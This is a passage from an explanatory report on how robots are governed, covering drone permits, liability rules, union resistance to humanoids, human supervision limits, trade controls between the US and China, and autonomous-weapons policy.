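American rules for drones are at an earlier stage. Part 107, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule still in force in early December 2026, requires most commercial operators to keep a drone in sight or apply for an individual waiver, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. A pilot may use a chain of observers, but this is impractical for inspecting dozens of miles of power lines after a storm.

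In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, which would replace most of these waivers with standard approvals, with permits for smaller, lower-risk operations and certificates for larger ones. The government missed its first deadline for the final rule, 1 February 2026. Harrison (2026) reports in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that the FAA sent the text to the White House's regulatory office on 10 July. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the rule was still under review on 3 December, with another deadline due that month.

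DroneXL (2026) blames the delay mainly on a dispute over right of way. Drones currently have to give way to aircraft with people on board. The proposal would reverse this in some low airspace for aircraft that don't broadcast their position, so private pilots would have to buy equipment or watch out for drones. Letting a machine act alone can create duties for people who never agreed to use it. A robot on a pavement would raise the same question of whether the machine or the people around it must give way.

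The FAA also has limited evidence. In the first phase of its BEYOND trial programme, drones made more than 48,000 flights out of the operator's sight, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAA Expands BEYOND Program to Advance Drone Operations*. Even if none had ended in a collision, the FAA could use the rule of three to exclude only rates above about one collision in 16,000 flights.

### What carries over to a general-purpose robot?

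A household robot does many different tasks, so its experience has no obvious measure like the miles a robotaxi drives. A thousand hours of folding towels is almost no evidence that it can safely carry hot coffee past a child. Suppose a regulator wanted proof that the robot causes harm in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts at each of 100 chores in each of 100 kinds of home. Each combination would need 3,000 attempts without harm, for a total of 30 million. Skills probably carry over between similar chores, which would reduce the number, but nobody knows by how much.

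The requirement for a new permit after every major change is also hard to apply to robots that keep learning. Adding a district to a robotaxi's area is a clear event that happens a few times a year, but a robot that learns from its owner may acquire a new task every week. Perlo and colleagues consider current policies for industrial robots and driverless cars insufficient for embodied AI, partly because high autonomy and continuous learning undermine established ways of testing.

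Some of California's methods would still work. A permit could name tasks and rooms instead of roads, so that a robot may fold laundry alone but may carry hot drinks only while an adult watches. A regulator could cap the number of robots until they have a track record, or ban one task after an accident without stopping the rest. These measures need software that reliably recognises which task the robot is doing. The software could easily get this wrong, for example when a robot carries a laundry basket with scissors in it.

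Rules would be harder to enforce in homes. A police officer can see a robotaxi run a red light, but no official sees a robot drop a knife in a private kitchen. Regulators would have to rely on hospital records, customers' complaints or data from the robot's own cameras. The camera data would be the most complete source, but also the one households would least welcome.

### Who pays when a robot hurts someone?

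Where no agency issues permits, the threat of paying damages is often the main legal pressure on companies. The EU has rewritten its rules on such damages in the Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853. Member states must turn it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that companies put on the market after that date.

If a kitchen robot scalds a guest, she has to show only that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her injury, not that the manufacturer was careless. Software now counts as a product, so the company that supplied the AI model may be liable alongside the robot's maker if the model was the defective part. A manufacturer also can't avoid liability by arguing that the robot was safe when it left the factory if the fault came from a later update under its control. Courts must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning.

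The guest would find it nearly impossible to prove a defect in a neural network. The directive therefore allows a court to order the company to disclose evidence, and to presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the guest shows that a defect is likely. The company can rebut either presumption. Perlo and colleagues ask whom a patient should blame if a highly autonomous surgical robot removes a healthy organ. The directive gives that patient better access to evidence, but it doesn't cover a surgeon or hospital that used a sound robot badly, whose liability depends on other national laws.

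Liability won't necessarily keep a person in charge, and damages can't undo an injury. Suppose one robot in 10,000 causes an injury each year, and each injury costs the company €500,000 in damages. The expected damages are then €50 per robot per year. No company would pay for a full-time supervisor to save that amount, though it might pay for a cheap sensor. The same comparison holds for any harm that is serious and rare.

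Insurers can act earlier because they set conditions before anything happens. They also have to account for uncertainty about injury rates when they set prices. After 1,000 robot-years without a serious injury, by the rule of three, the rate could still be as high as three injuries per 1,000 robots a year. At €500,000 per injury, that is €1,500 per robot a year, 30 times the expected cost in the example. An insurer may charge more to cover this risk, exclude homes with small children, or require supervision until it has more data.

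Some of that data exists for driverless cars. Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re examined claims over 25.3 million driverless miles and found two for bodily injury, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers over the same distance. No comparable record exists for humanoids in homes. Insurers' influence is also limited. California requires manufacturers to show that they can pay damages, but Covington notes that they may insure themselves or post a bond instead of buying a policy. A large company can therefore proceed even if every insurer refuses, though a small one may not be able to.

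### Can workers keep robots out?

In factories, employees may have more immediate power than courts or insurers. Hyundai Motor, the South Korean carmaker that owns Boston Dynamics, plans to use that company's humanoid robot, Atlas, at its plant in the US state of Georgia from 2028 and later at other plants. In January 2026, Hyundai's Korean union said that "not a single robot" could enter a workplace without its agreement, according to The Korea Times (2026).

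The union then made jobs part of its annual wage negotiations. Lee's *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* (2026) reports that it demanded "guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI" and that over 86% of its roughly 40,000 members voted for a strike. Partial strikes began in July, and on 21 August the union held its first full-day strike in ten years. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) puts lost production at about 55,200 cars and lost sales at over 2.3 trillion won.

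According to an article relayed by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, this was the first time a dispute over humanoids stopped production in the car industry. But the union was also striking for higher bonuses and a later retirement age, so the losses don't measure how strongly workers opposed the robots.

AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026) reports that Hyundai and its union agreed to discuss employment when the company introduces new businesses, and that Hyundai will hire 500 technical workers by 2028. Hyundai also promised to share information on new projects. The settlement contained neither a veto nor a guarantee of employment. The Straits Times' *Hyundai Motor's South Korean union approves wage deal* (2026) reports that 61.55% of the members who voted approved the deal. Given the turnout reported in Korea JoongAng Daily's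 *Hyundai Motor union approves wage deal*, that is about 48% of all members.

A duty to talk can delay the introduction of robots, but it doesn't let the union block them. The union's position is weakest abroad. Three weeks after the vote, *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* (Lee, 2026) reported that a centre in Georgia was training Atlas at full scale and that the group planned to use about 25,000 of the robots worldwide. Better wage deals for the union also strengthen the financial case for robots. The union values the 2026 deal at 40.84 million won per member, nearly three times the estimated annual cost of maintaining an Atlas, although that cost excludes the purchase price.

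The two sides are also discussing a change from hourly pay to a monthly salary, which would protect workers' income if robots reduced their overtime, according to Financial News' *Robots Are Taking Our Overtime Pay* (2026).

Strong unions don't always resist humanoid robots. Sarah Chea (2026) notes in Korea JoongAng Daily that carmakers in Europe met little union opposition when they introduced humanoids, and that Tesla, which has no company-wide union, doesn't have to negotiate. But small trials like these threaten few jobs, and opposition may grow if companies order thousands of robots.

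### What can a human supervisor do?

Regulators, insurers and unions can all demand that a person stay in charge. This precaution is sensible only if the person can notice a problem and act in time.

People are bad at watching for rare events. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. A more reliable robot makes this worse, because its supervisor sees fewer errors, expects fewer and gets less practice at correcting them.

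In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The safety driver, who was supposed to supervise the car, was streaming a video on her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. An attentive driver would probably have had time to brake. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors didn't charge Uber.

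One person watching several robots faces another problem, because robots don't take turns to fail. The estimate of about 80 factory robots per person, each stopping for ten minutes every 14 hours, holds only if each failure begins just as the last one ends. If failures come at random and vary in length, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait for help:

$$W = s\,\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

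where $s$ is the average time one failure takes and $\rho$ is the share of the supervisor's time that failures occupy. With 42 robots, the supervisor is busy half the time and a robot waits about ten minutes. With 75 robots, it waits about an hour and a half. A robot that has stopped beside a conveyor can wait that long, but a robot that is holding a hot pan can't.

Robotaxi companies mostly don't ask remote staff to prevent collisions. California's rules distinguish remote drivers, who steer the car, from remote assistants, who advise it, for example on whether to go round a parked lorry. The rules also require companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. A car travelling at 40 kilometres per hour covers about 330 metres in that time, so its own software has to do the braking. Remote help works because the car can usually stop and wait for it.

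A remote supervisor has real control if the robot can wait safely for a decision, the supervisor can see what matters, and the robot obeys. A two-legged robot that has begun to fall meets none of these conditions, since it may hit the floor before the supervisor has looked at the right screen. A learned policy may also produce 20 motion targets a second, too many for a person to approve one by one. A person can instead approve goals, such as "carry the coffee to the table", and refuse those that look dangerous, but an approved goal may become dangerous later if a child runs into the robot's path. The same limits of time and attention apply to rules that require human judgment over weapons.

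Companies could test their supervisors as they test their machines, by staging unannounced hazards and counting how many the supervisors catch. By the rule of three, a supervisor would have to catch about 300 staged hazards in a row for the company to show with 95% confidence that the supervisor misses fewer than one in 100.

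## Why do governments restrict trade in robots and the arming of them?

Governments restrict trade in robots and the arming of them mostly to prevent deliberate harm, whereas safety standards and permits are meant to prevent accidents. A foreign intelligence service could watch a family through the cameras of the family's kitchen robot, and an army could deploy a robot that kills without anyone choosing the target. Trade restrictions also protect domestic manufacturers, and governments rarely say how much of their motive is security and how much is protecting industry.

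### What did the United States ban?

On 28 July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission, which approves electronic devices that transmit signals, added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of security risks. The rule applies to robots from every foreign country, though headlines such as FBC News' *Trump administration bans new Chinese humanoid robots, to protect US AI buildout* (2026) described it as a ban on Chinese humanoids.

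The official notice, FCC (2026), cites the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019 as its authority. That law requires the FCC to list equipment once the government's security agencies determine that it poses an unacceptable risk. A group of agencies convened by the White House had sent the FCC such a determination the day before the notice. Listed equipment can't get the authorisation that most electronic devices need before anyone may import or sell them.

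The ban covers only new models. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), people may keep the robots they own, shops may still import and sell models the agency has already approved, and the federal government may still buy and use foreign robots.

According to the law firm Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), a covered robot moves on the ground at a distance from its operator, weighs more than 4.4 pounds (two kilograms), and has a sensor, a data connection and controlling software. This includes humanoids, four-legged robots, warehouse vehicles and many household robots. It excludes robotic arms fixed to a factory floor, cars, medical devices and drones, which are listed separately.

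A robot counts as foreign unless it is made in the United States and American parts account for more than 65% of the cost of its components:

$$\frac{D}{D+F} > 0.65$$

where $D$ is the cost of the American components and $F$ the cost of the foreign ones. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. Parts from allies count as foreign, which has an odd effect. Morgan Stanley researchers, cited in UA.News' *China to restrict exports of robots and components from December 29* (2026), put a humanoid's set of actuators at about $22,000 from China and $58,000 on average from other countries. A robot with the Chinese set passes if its American parts cost more than about $41,000. With a $58,000 set from Japan, it would need about $108,000 worth. A company that can't buy American actuators is therefore more likely to pass with Chinese ones.

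Manufacturers can apply to the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, for an exemption. The department has granted exemptions in batches since September, according to Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026).

### Is the American ban about security or industry?

The security agencies gave three main reasons. Networked robots collect data that could help a foreign power watch Americans, an attacker could "remotely commandeer the robots", and the country would depend on foreign suppliers.

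There is good evidence that the first two are technically possible. Sidley reports that the agencies relied partly on a 2026 security flaw that exposed camera feeds and floor plans from thousands of household robots. In 2025 the security company Alias Robotics reported that a Unitree G1 sent data about its own condition to servers in China every five minutes without notifying the user. Neither case shows a government spying through a robot or taking one over. The flaw is also little reason to prefer robots made in a particular country, because an American robot with a badly protected server would be just as exposed.

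The ban on new models doesn't make old ones safer, and it nearly made them less safe, because FCC rules would have barred manufacturers from changing listed robots at all, even to install a security patch. The FCC had to waive those rules on the same day, until at least January 2029.

The industrial motive is easier to document. Companies that want an exemption must state how many people they will hire in the United States, how much factory space they will add and how much they will invest, although these commitments don't make a camera harder to hack. The newsletter Policy Gradients, which supports the ban, calls it primarily a security measure but also welcomes the "protected commercial market" it creates for American manufacturers. China accused the United States of overstretching national security to suppress Chinese companies, according to RTHK's *China hits back at US import ban on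 humanoid robots* (2026).

The rule's scope partly supports that criticism. An earlier American rule on internet-connected cars applied only to products linked to China or Russia. A similar rule for robots would be enough if the only worry were Chinese or Russian spying, but the actual ban also blocks new models from Japan and Germany.

Dependence on imports belongs to both categories, since a country that can't build robots in peacetime can't quickly start in a war. In October 2026 President Trump declared imports of robots and industrial machinery a threat to national security, including fixed factory arms, which the FCC doesn't restrict. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Proclamation On Imports Of Robotics, Industrial Machinery* (2026) summarises the Commerce Department's findings that the United States imports most types of robots and produces less than it consumes, yet doesn't fully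 use its existing factories. Trump imposed no tariffs and gave officials 180 days to report on talks with trading partners.

### Bills in Congress

The FCC ban leaves federal agencies free to use foreign robots, so several bills would restrict those purchases. The Humanoid ROBOT Act would bar federal agencies and their contractors from using humanoids developed by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, according to *Cassidy Introduces Legislation to Protect Americans from Foreign Robots* (2025), from Senator Bill Cassidy's office. Cassidy and a Democrat, Chris Coons, introduced the bill on 20 November 2025, and it went to the banking committee the same day, according to the official text, the U.S. Senate's *S. 3275* (2025). In June 2026, Congress Docket's *Humanoid ROBOT Act of 2025* (2025) listed no further action.

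Two later proposals would restrict federal purchases of robots made by foreign adversaries. A bill announced in *Cotton, Schumer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026) would ban federal agencies from buying or operating any such ground robot. The GUARD Act would stop only the Pentagon from buying humanoids from those countries. The House passed it in July as part of the annual defence bill, but Cleary Trade Watch (2026) expects little practical effect because the Pentagon already faces restrictions on what it may buy. As of mid-October, the Senate's version of the defence bill had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026).

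### What does China control?

China announced its own restrictions on 30 November 2026. From 29 December, exporters need a licence to sell certain legged robots, joints, software and technologies abroad. Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots* (2026), from a state-run newspaper, gives the thresholds for movement:

| Ability | Robots on legs | Robots with wheels on their legs |
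|---|---|---|
| Top speed | 20 km/h | 25 km/h |
| Range | 15 km | 25 km |
| Jump | 60 cm | 100 cm |
| Obstacle it can climb | 30 cm | 80 cm |

Other criteria are a weight of at least 80 kilograms with batteries or 65 without, stable operation at 55°C or above or at −30°C or below, and radio or satellite communication. Global Times reports that a legged robot needs to meet only one criterion. Read literally, that would cover nearly every legged robot, because Wi-Fi is a form of radio communication. *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, instead describes controls on some of the most advanced machines. Which humanoids need a licence is also unclear, because Global Times mentions an exclusion for some two-legged robots, while Bloomberg reports that the controls apply to two-legged machines.

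The limit on joints is more precise. A joint is controlled if it was designed for a controlled robot and produces more than 200 newton-metres of torque and more than 100 newton-metres per kilogram of its own weight. A 250-newton-metre joint meets both numerical conditions if it weighs two kilograms, but not if it weighs three. Many weaker joints for arms and small humanoids should therefore remain free of controls.

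The controls on software and know-how are much broader because they apply to products designed for any legged robot, however small or slow. They cover operating systems, simulators, systems for collecting data and training models, dexterous hands and the coordination of robot swarms. Technology for controlling movement is exempt if it is used for basic research.

The commerce ministry names two military uses, reconnaissance and explosives disposal, neither of which involves attacking anyone. Rediff's *China Imposes Export Controls On Walking Robots* (2026) quotes the Chinese military expert Song Zhongping, who warned that people could also turn humanoids into lethal weapons. The Business Times' *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026) cites a Reuters report from September that China's defence industry was speeding up research on humanoids. The thresholds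 fit a military concern fairly well, because a household robot has no need to work at −30°C or run at 20 kilometres per hour, which is 11 times the walking speed that China recommends near people.

A military concern explains the controls on simulators and training software less well. The timing also suggests a bargaining motive, since China announced the controls four months after the American ban and about two weeks before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Bloomberg that China was systematically controlling technologies in which its companies play a key role. Chinese companies make nearly all humanoids, so a licence requirement lets China put pressure on foreign robot makers even if it refuses few licences.

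Chinese exporters bear part of the cost of the controls, so the controls don't simply protect Chinese industry. Unitree earns over 40% of its revenue abroad, and its shares fell as much as 9.2% after the announcement. American manufacturers face pressure from both governments. Tesla uses many Chinese parts in its Optimus humanoid. If China refused a licence for the strongest joints, replacements could add up to $36,000 to the cost of a robot, based on Morgan Stanley's averages.

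### Who chooses the target?

Armies already use robots to carry supplies and inspect bombs, and few people object. The dispute over "killer robots" concerns the decision to attack, which can work in three ways:

- A person chooses each target. The operator of an armed drone sees a vehicle on a screen and decides to fire, even if software then guides the missile.
- The machine chooses, but a person can intervene. A ship's defensive gun can pick out and shoot at incoming missiles while an operator watches and can stop it.
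- The machine chooses and nobody can intervene in time. Israel's Harpy, in use since the 1990s, is a drone that searches an area for enemy radar and dives into it.

People who are formally able to intervene may be unable to do so in practice. In 2003 American Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Official reviews criticised the system's heavy automation and crews' readiness to trust it. A person who has a few seconds to decide and sees only the computer's classification of a target has little basis for overruling it.

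### What does American policy require?

The United States does not forbid weapons that choose their own targets. Its main policy on them is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. This includes weapons that an operator can override.

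The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate", and the judgment can come early, for example when a commander decides where and for how long to release a weapon. Developers must test the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy trying to disrupt it. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before development and before use in the field. Some supervised defences, such as a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, don't need this review, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

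Since the directive is department policy, the department can also change it without a vote in Congress. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urges Congress to put limits on military AI into the 2027 defence act, which officials couldn't rewrite on their own.

### What did the United Nations talks achieve?

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate arms. In September 2026 its expert group agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to news.at's *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht*. The definition had long been a main point of dispute.

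Campaigners then wanted the review conference, which meets every five years, to start real negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to write a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

The conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended in the early hours of 21 November without that mandate. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing the Associated Press, reports that countries agreed to continue work on a possible international instrument until 2028 but didn't commit to making it legally binding. Russia had delayed the talks, and its objections to procedure led to some formal sessions being cancelled, according to the Greek news site InfoCom.

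About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. Brazil, Ireland and Norway were among those pushing for negotiations, and Ukraine, which uses many military drones, supported or at least accepted the idea of a protocol. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, and the organisation Lex International also counts India among the main opponents. China has said it supports a ban, but the definition it proposed in 2022 would cover few if any existing weapons, because it includes only those that, among other things, nobody can stop once they start and that keep learning on their own.

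Because the convention works by consensus, any of its 128 members can block an agreement. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate elsewhere, as other governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. Those treaties came about quickly, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons could also fail to attract the major powers, and lose members when the threat of war made it most needed.

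### Companies and police

In October 2022 six companies, including Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics and Unitree, pledged not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots or help others do so. They also promised to review customers' plans "when possible". The pledge concerns products that anyone can buy, and the companies said they didn't object to technologies governments already used for defence.

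A pledge binds only those who sign it, and a buyer can ignore it. In 2021 Ghost Robotics, an American company that didn't sign, exhibited a four-legged robot carrying a rifle. In 2024 Chinese soldiers appeared in an exercise in Cambodia with armed robot dogs that resembled Unitree's. Unitree said it didn't sell to the military, which may be true, since its robots are easy to buy through third parties.

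In 2016, Dallas police used a remote-controlled robot carrying an explosive to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead. A person chose the target, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not have applied. A 2021 California law requires local elected bodies to approve police policies on military equipment, including robots, so the rules can differ from place to place. San Francisco's supervisors voted in November 2022 to let police use lethal force with robots in extreme cases, then reversed the decision a week later after protests.

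### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed the terms on which the US military could use Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic prohibited their use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded permission for all lawful uses. Officials said they had no plans for either prohibited use, but that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful operations the military could carry out.

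Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused in February. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary for defence, but argued that current models weren't reliable enough for them. He offered to help with research to improve them. His condition was a limit imposed because of an engineering one, and the reason for it would disappear if the models became reliable.

On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers an enemy might exploit. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's actions. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

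OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. The agreement bars the military from using OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law or department policy requires human control. Since Directive 3000.09 doesn't always require a person to choose or approve the target, this is a weaker safeguard than Anthropic's condition would have been.

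The Pentagon reasonably argued that elected governments, not companies, should set military policy. But a company knows its product's weaknesses better than a buyer does, and a manufacturer that warns against using its motor at 200°C isn't taking over the government's job. That argument applies to reliability and doesn't give a company the same authority on moral questions.

### The case for a ban and the military's reply

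Campaigners argue that a machine can't weigh the value of a life, that nobody may be responsible when it kills the wrong person, and that cheap autonomous weapons would make wars easier to start. An army of machines would also have no soldiers who might refuse an unlawful order.

The practical objection is that even an accurate machine can kill many civilians. Suppose that a weapon searches a town with 10 fighters and 1,000 civilians. It recognises 99% of the fighters and mistakes only 1% of the civilians for fighters. The share of its targets who really are fighters is

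$$\frac{0.99 \times 10}{0.99 \times 10 + 0.01 \times 1{,}000} \approx 0.50$$

so about half of the people it attacks are civilians. The same weapon would do far better on a battlefield with few civilians, which is why accuracy in a test doesn't establish that a weapon is lawful to use everywhere.

Military planners reply that people also kill civilians by mistake, sometimes out of fear, anger or exhaustion, and that a machine has no need to shoot first to save itself. They also argue that existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, whatever the weapon. Their best argument is that a human operator may be too slow. A missile flying at 300 metres per second reaches a ship from six kilometres away in 20 seconds. If ten arrive together, an operator has two seconds for each. Enemies can also jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and a drone that needs approval for each attack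 then can't attack at all.

These replies are strong for missile defence but weak for hunting people in a town, where there is usually more time and mistakes are harder to avoid. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed rules along these lines in 2021. They would ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and restrict the rest by type of target, place and duration, which would still allow a ship to defend itself.

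They would do less to solve the problem of jammed drones and would be hard to enforce. Two drones may differ only in whether their software waits for approval, and an army could remove that step with an update after an inspection.

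## What reasons are given for limiting robots, and are they sound?

Most robots will never be near a battlefield, and the usual reasons for limiting them are more ordinary. Perlo and colleagues sort the risks into four groups, which they admit overlap:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Physical | Deliberate attacks, and accidents such as putting a full glass of milk on a tilted table |
| Informational | Recording private life, giving users false information |
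| Economic | Lost jobs, inequality, power in the hands of those who own the robots |
| Social | Discrimination, unclear responsibility, unhealthy attachment |

Six arguments for limiting robots are common in safety policy, all based on these risks. They support different limits. For example, a good reason to make a robot lighter may not be a reason to keep it out of a home.

### Physical harm can't be undone

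One argument for limiting robots assumes that they will sometimes act wrongly and that some of the resulting injuries will be permanent. Francesco Stella, chief executive of a Swiss robot maker called Embodied AI, makes this argument, saying that people can tolerate a chatbot's errors because they review its output before acting on it, while a robot's mistakes take effect immediately (Embodied AI, 2026).

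There is little evidence that humanoids have injured people. Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme*, a Romanian article, describes two incidents from 2026. A humanoid in China kicked its developer during a demonstration without injuring him, and one in a Russian shop made kicking movements towards a customer who had pushed it. The Russian robot may have been following a program or a remote operator. Perlo and colleagues cite several reports that injuries in industry increased after companies introduced AI-controlled robots, although a faster pace of work could also explain such an increase.

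The main objection to limiting robots because they can cause permanent injuries is that stairs, knives and cars can too, and people still use them. Doing without a robot can also cause permanent harm, for example if an old man breaks his hip reaching for a glass that a robot could have handed him. Permanent harm makes an accident worse, but a regulator still has to consider how likely the accident is.

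The argument best supports limits on the robot's body. Embodied AI's robot has its motors in the torso, so its arms are light and give way on contact, and it has wheels instead of legs. But a light robot can still be strong. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) claims that 1X's soft, 30-kilogram humanoid can lift 68 kilograms. Stopping on contact also has limits. According to Fast Company's *China is deploying the first home cleaning humanoid robot butlers*, sensors on the SeeLight S1, a Chinese household robot, are supposed to stop it when it touches a child. This could prevent crushing, but it would come too late if the robot were holding a hot pan.

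### Nobody can test every case

Homes vary in too many ways to test a robot in every condition. If a tester describes a room by only 20 features, such as lighting and floor type, each with three possible values, there are $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, combinations. A learned policy that works in one of them may fail in another. Figure had to run two models in home trials to learn how much its data on human behaviour helped. The model trained without that data completed 9% of tasks, compared with 56% for the full version, according to Market Business News.

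But nobody tests people in every case either. A driving examiner, for example, watches a learner for less than an hour. Engineers can also estimate a failure rate from a random sample. By the rule of three, 3,000 attempts without harm support a rate below one in 1,000, however many combinations exist.

The sample has to resemble the robot's later use, though, and the comparison with people fails here. A driving examiner can assume that a learner who stops for a child in a red coat will also stop for one in a blue coat, but that assumption needs testing when a robot runs on a learned policy.

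This argument supports restricting robots to the tasks and places in which their makers have tested them. Perlo and colleagues recommend that each system have a "model card" stating how developers trained it, how it scored on safety tests and where it should operate. Governments could make those boundaries binding. Perlo and colleagues also mention a stricter option, allowing only systems that are "quantifiably proven safe". But a proof covers only the properties that developers choose to prove, so a robot whose arm is proven never to exceed a certain force could still put the milk on the tilted table.

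### One fault can affect every robot

Robots of the same model usually run the same software, so a single bad update or attack can affect all of them at once. Suppose that each of $n = 10{,}000$ robots has a probability $p = 0.001$ of a dangerous fault on a given day. The average is ten faults a day whether the robots fail separately or together, but the typical variation around it is very different:

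$$\sigma_{\text{separate}} = \sqrt{np(1-p)} \approx 3 \qquad \sigma_{\text{shared}} = n\sqrt{p(1-p)} \approx 316$$

If the robots fail separately, hospitals see a few injuries every day, but a shared fault causes none for almost three years on average and then makes 10,000 robots fail on the same day.

The premises are sound. The security flaw that exposed thousands of household robots in 2026 was a shared fault, though it leaked data and injured nobody. Governments have begun to respond. Perlo and colleagues note that China regulates remote software updates for driverless cars because an update can contain bugs or conceal defects. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product. The Act's reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer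 and more secure digital products* (2026).

The best objection is that shared software also lets the maker fix a fault in every robot at once. After one robot scalds someone, the maker can correct all 10,000 overnight, whereas other drivers don't learn from one human driver's carelessness.

Manufacturers can keep most of this advantage by updating robots in stages. If 100 robots run a new version for a week and it causes one fault per 1,000 robot-days, the maker has about a 50% chance of seeing the fault before the other 9,900 robots receive it. Staging doesn't help against a fault that appears in every robot on the same date, or against an attacker who waits until the update has reached every robot. For those cases, each robot needs a stop that works without the network.

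### Nobody can be held responsible

A robot can't pay damages, and its maker, the supplier of its AI model and its owner can each blame the others. Perlo and colleagues ask who is at fault if a new model runs on old hardware and someone gets hurt.

Legislators can solve much of this problem by naming who is responsible. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates an "Authorised Self-Driving Entity", usually the manufacturer or fleet operator, which takes the legal place of the driver. The EU's new product liability rules make it harder for companies to pass on the blame. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) notes that a manufacturer remains fully liable even if a hacker exploited a weakness in its product. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that German courts will also be able to order evidence from suppliers and software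 companies that aren't being sued. In Italy, people harmed by an AI system can sue the liability insurer directly, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*.

The remaining gaps mostly depend on when and where a product is sold. The new EU rules don't cover older products, so The Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) predicts that the old and new rules will operate side by side for about ten years. Britain's Law Commission has proposed similar rules but won't report until late 2027.

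Uncertainty about who is to blame when a robot causes harm is the weakest of the six arguments for limiting what robots do. It supports requiring insurance, a named responsible company and a recorder that preserves evidence. If these are in place, uncertainty about blame is no longer a reason to keep a robot from tasks such as carrying soup.

### Robots record private life and invite attachment

A household robot needs cameras to work, and some recordings leave the home. SMARTmania reports that NEO's remote operators see a home through two wide-angle cameras at about adult eye height. NEO's maker, 1X, promises to blur people, to let operators connect only when the owner agrees, and to make data sharing optional. But blurring people doesn't hide letters on a table, and visitors may not have agreed to be filmed.

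Privacy is a good reason to limit what a home robot records, where it goes and who can watch, but not how fast it moves. Unlike a human carer, a robot can store hours of video on a company's server. Still, phones and smart speakers also record people at home, and some people may prefer a robot with a camera to a stranger when they need help in the bathroom. That is a good argument for letting adults choose.

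Attachment is harder to judge as a reason for limits. Perlo and colleagues warn that people may come to depend on robots and suffer when a company alters the robots or erases their memories. China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026) reports that Chinese experts and regulators want clear limits on companion robots, which China's planned ethics standard would begin to set. Under the EU's new liability rules, people can claim compensation for medically recognised psychological harm, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026).

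However, attachment may be part of how these robots help. Market Business News describes a 2025 review of 41 studies of robots for older people, which found benefits for depression and quality of life but also concerns about usability and safety. A ban on companionship would remove those benefits. A narrower rule could forbid companies from using the attachment to sell things, or require them to give notice before an update changes the robot's personality. People with dementia need more protection because they may not understand that the company can change or remove the robot.

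### Jobs may disappear faster than people can adapt

This argument assumes that robots can replace workers and will do so faster than workers can find or learn other jobs. The evidence that they can replace workers is fairly good. *Robots and Jobs* (2020), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, estimated that one more industrial robot per 1,000 American workers reduced the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%.

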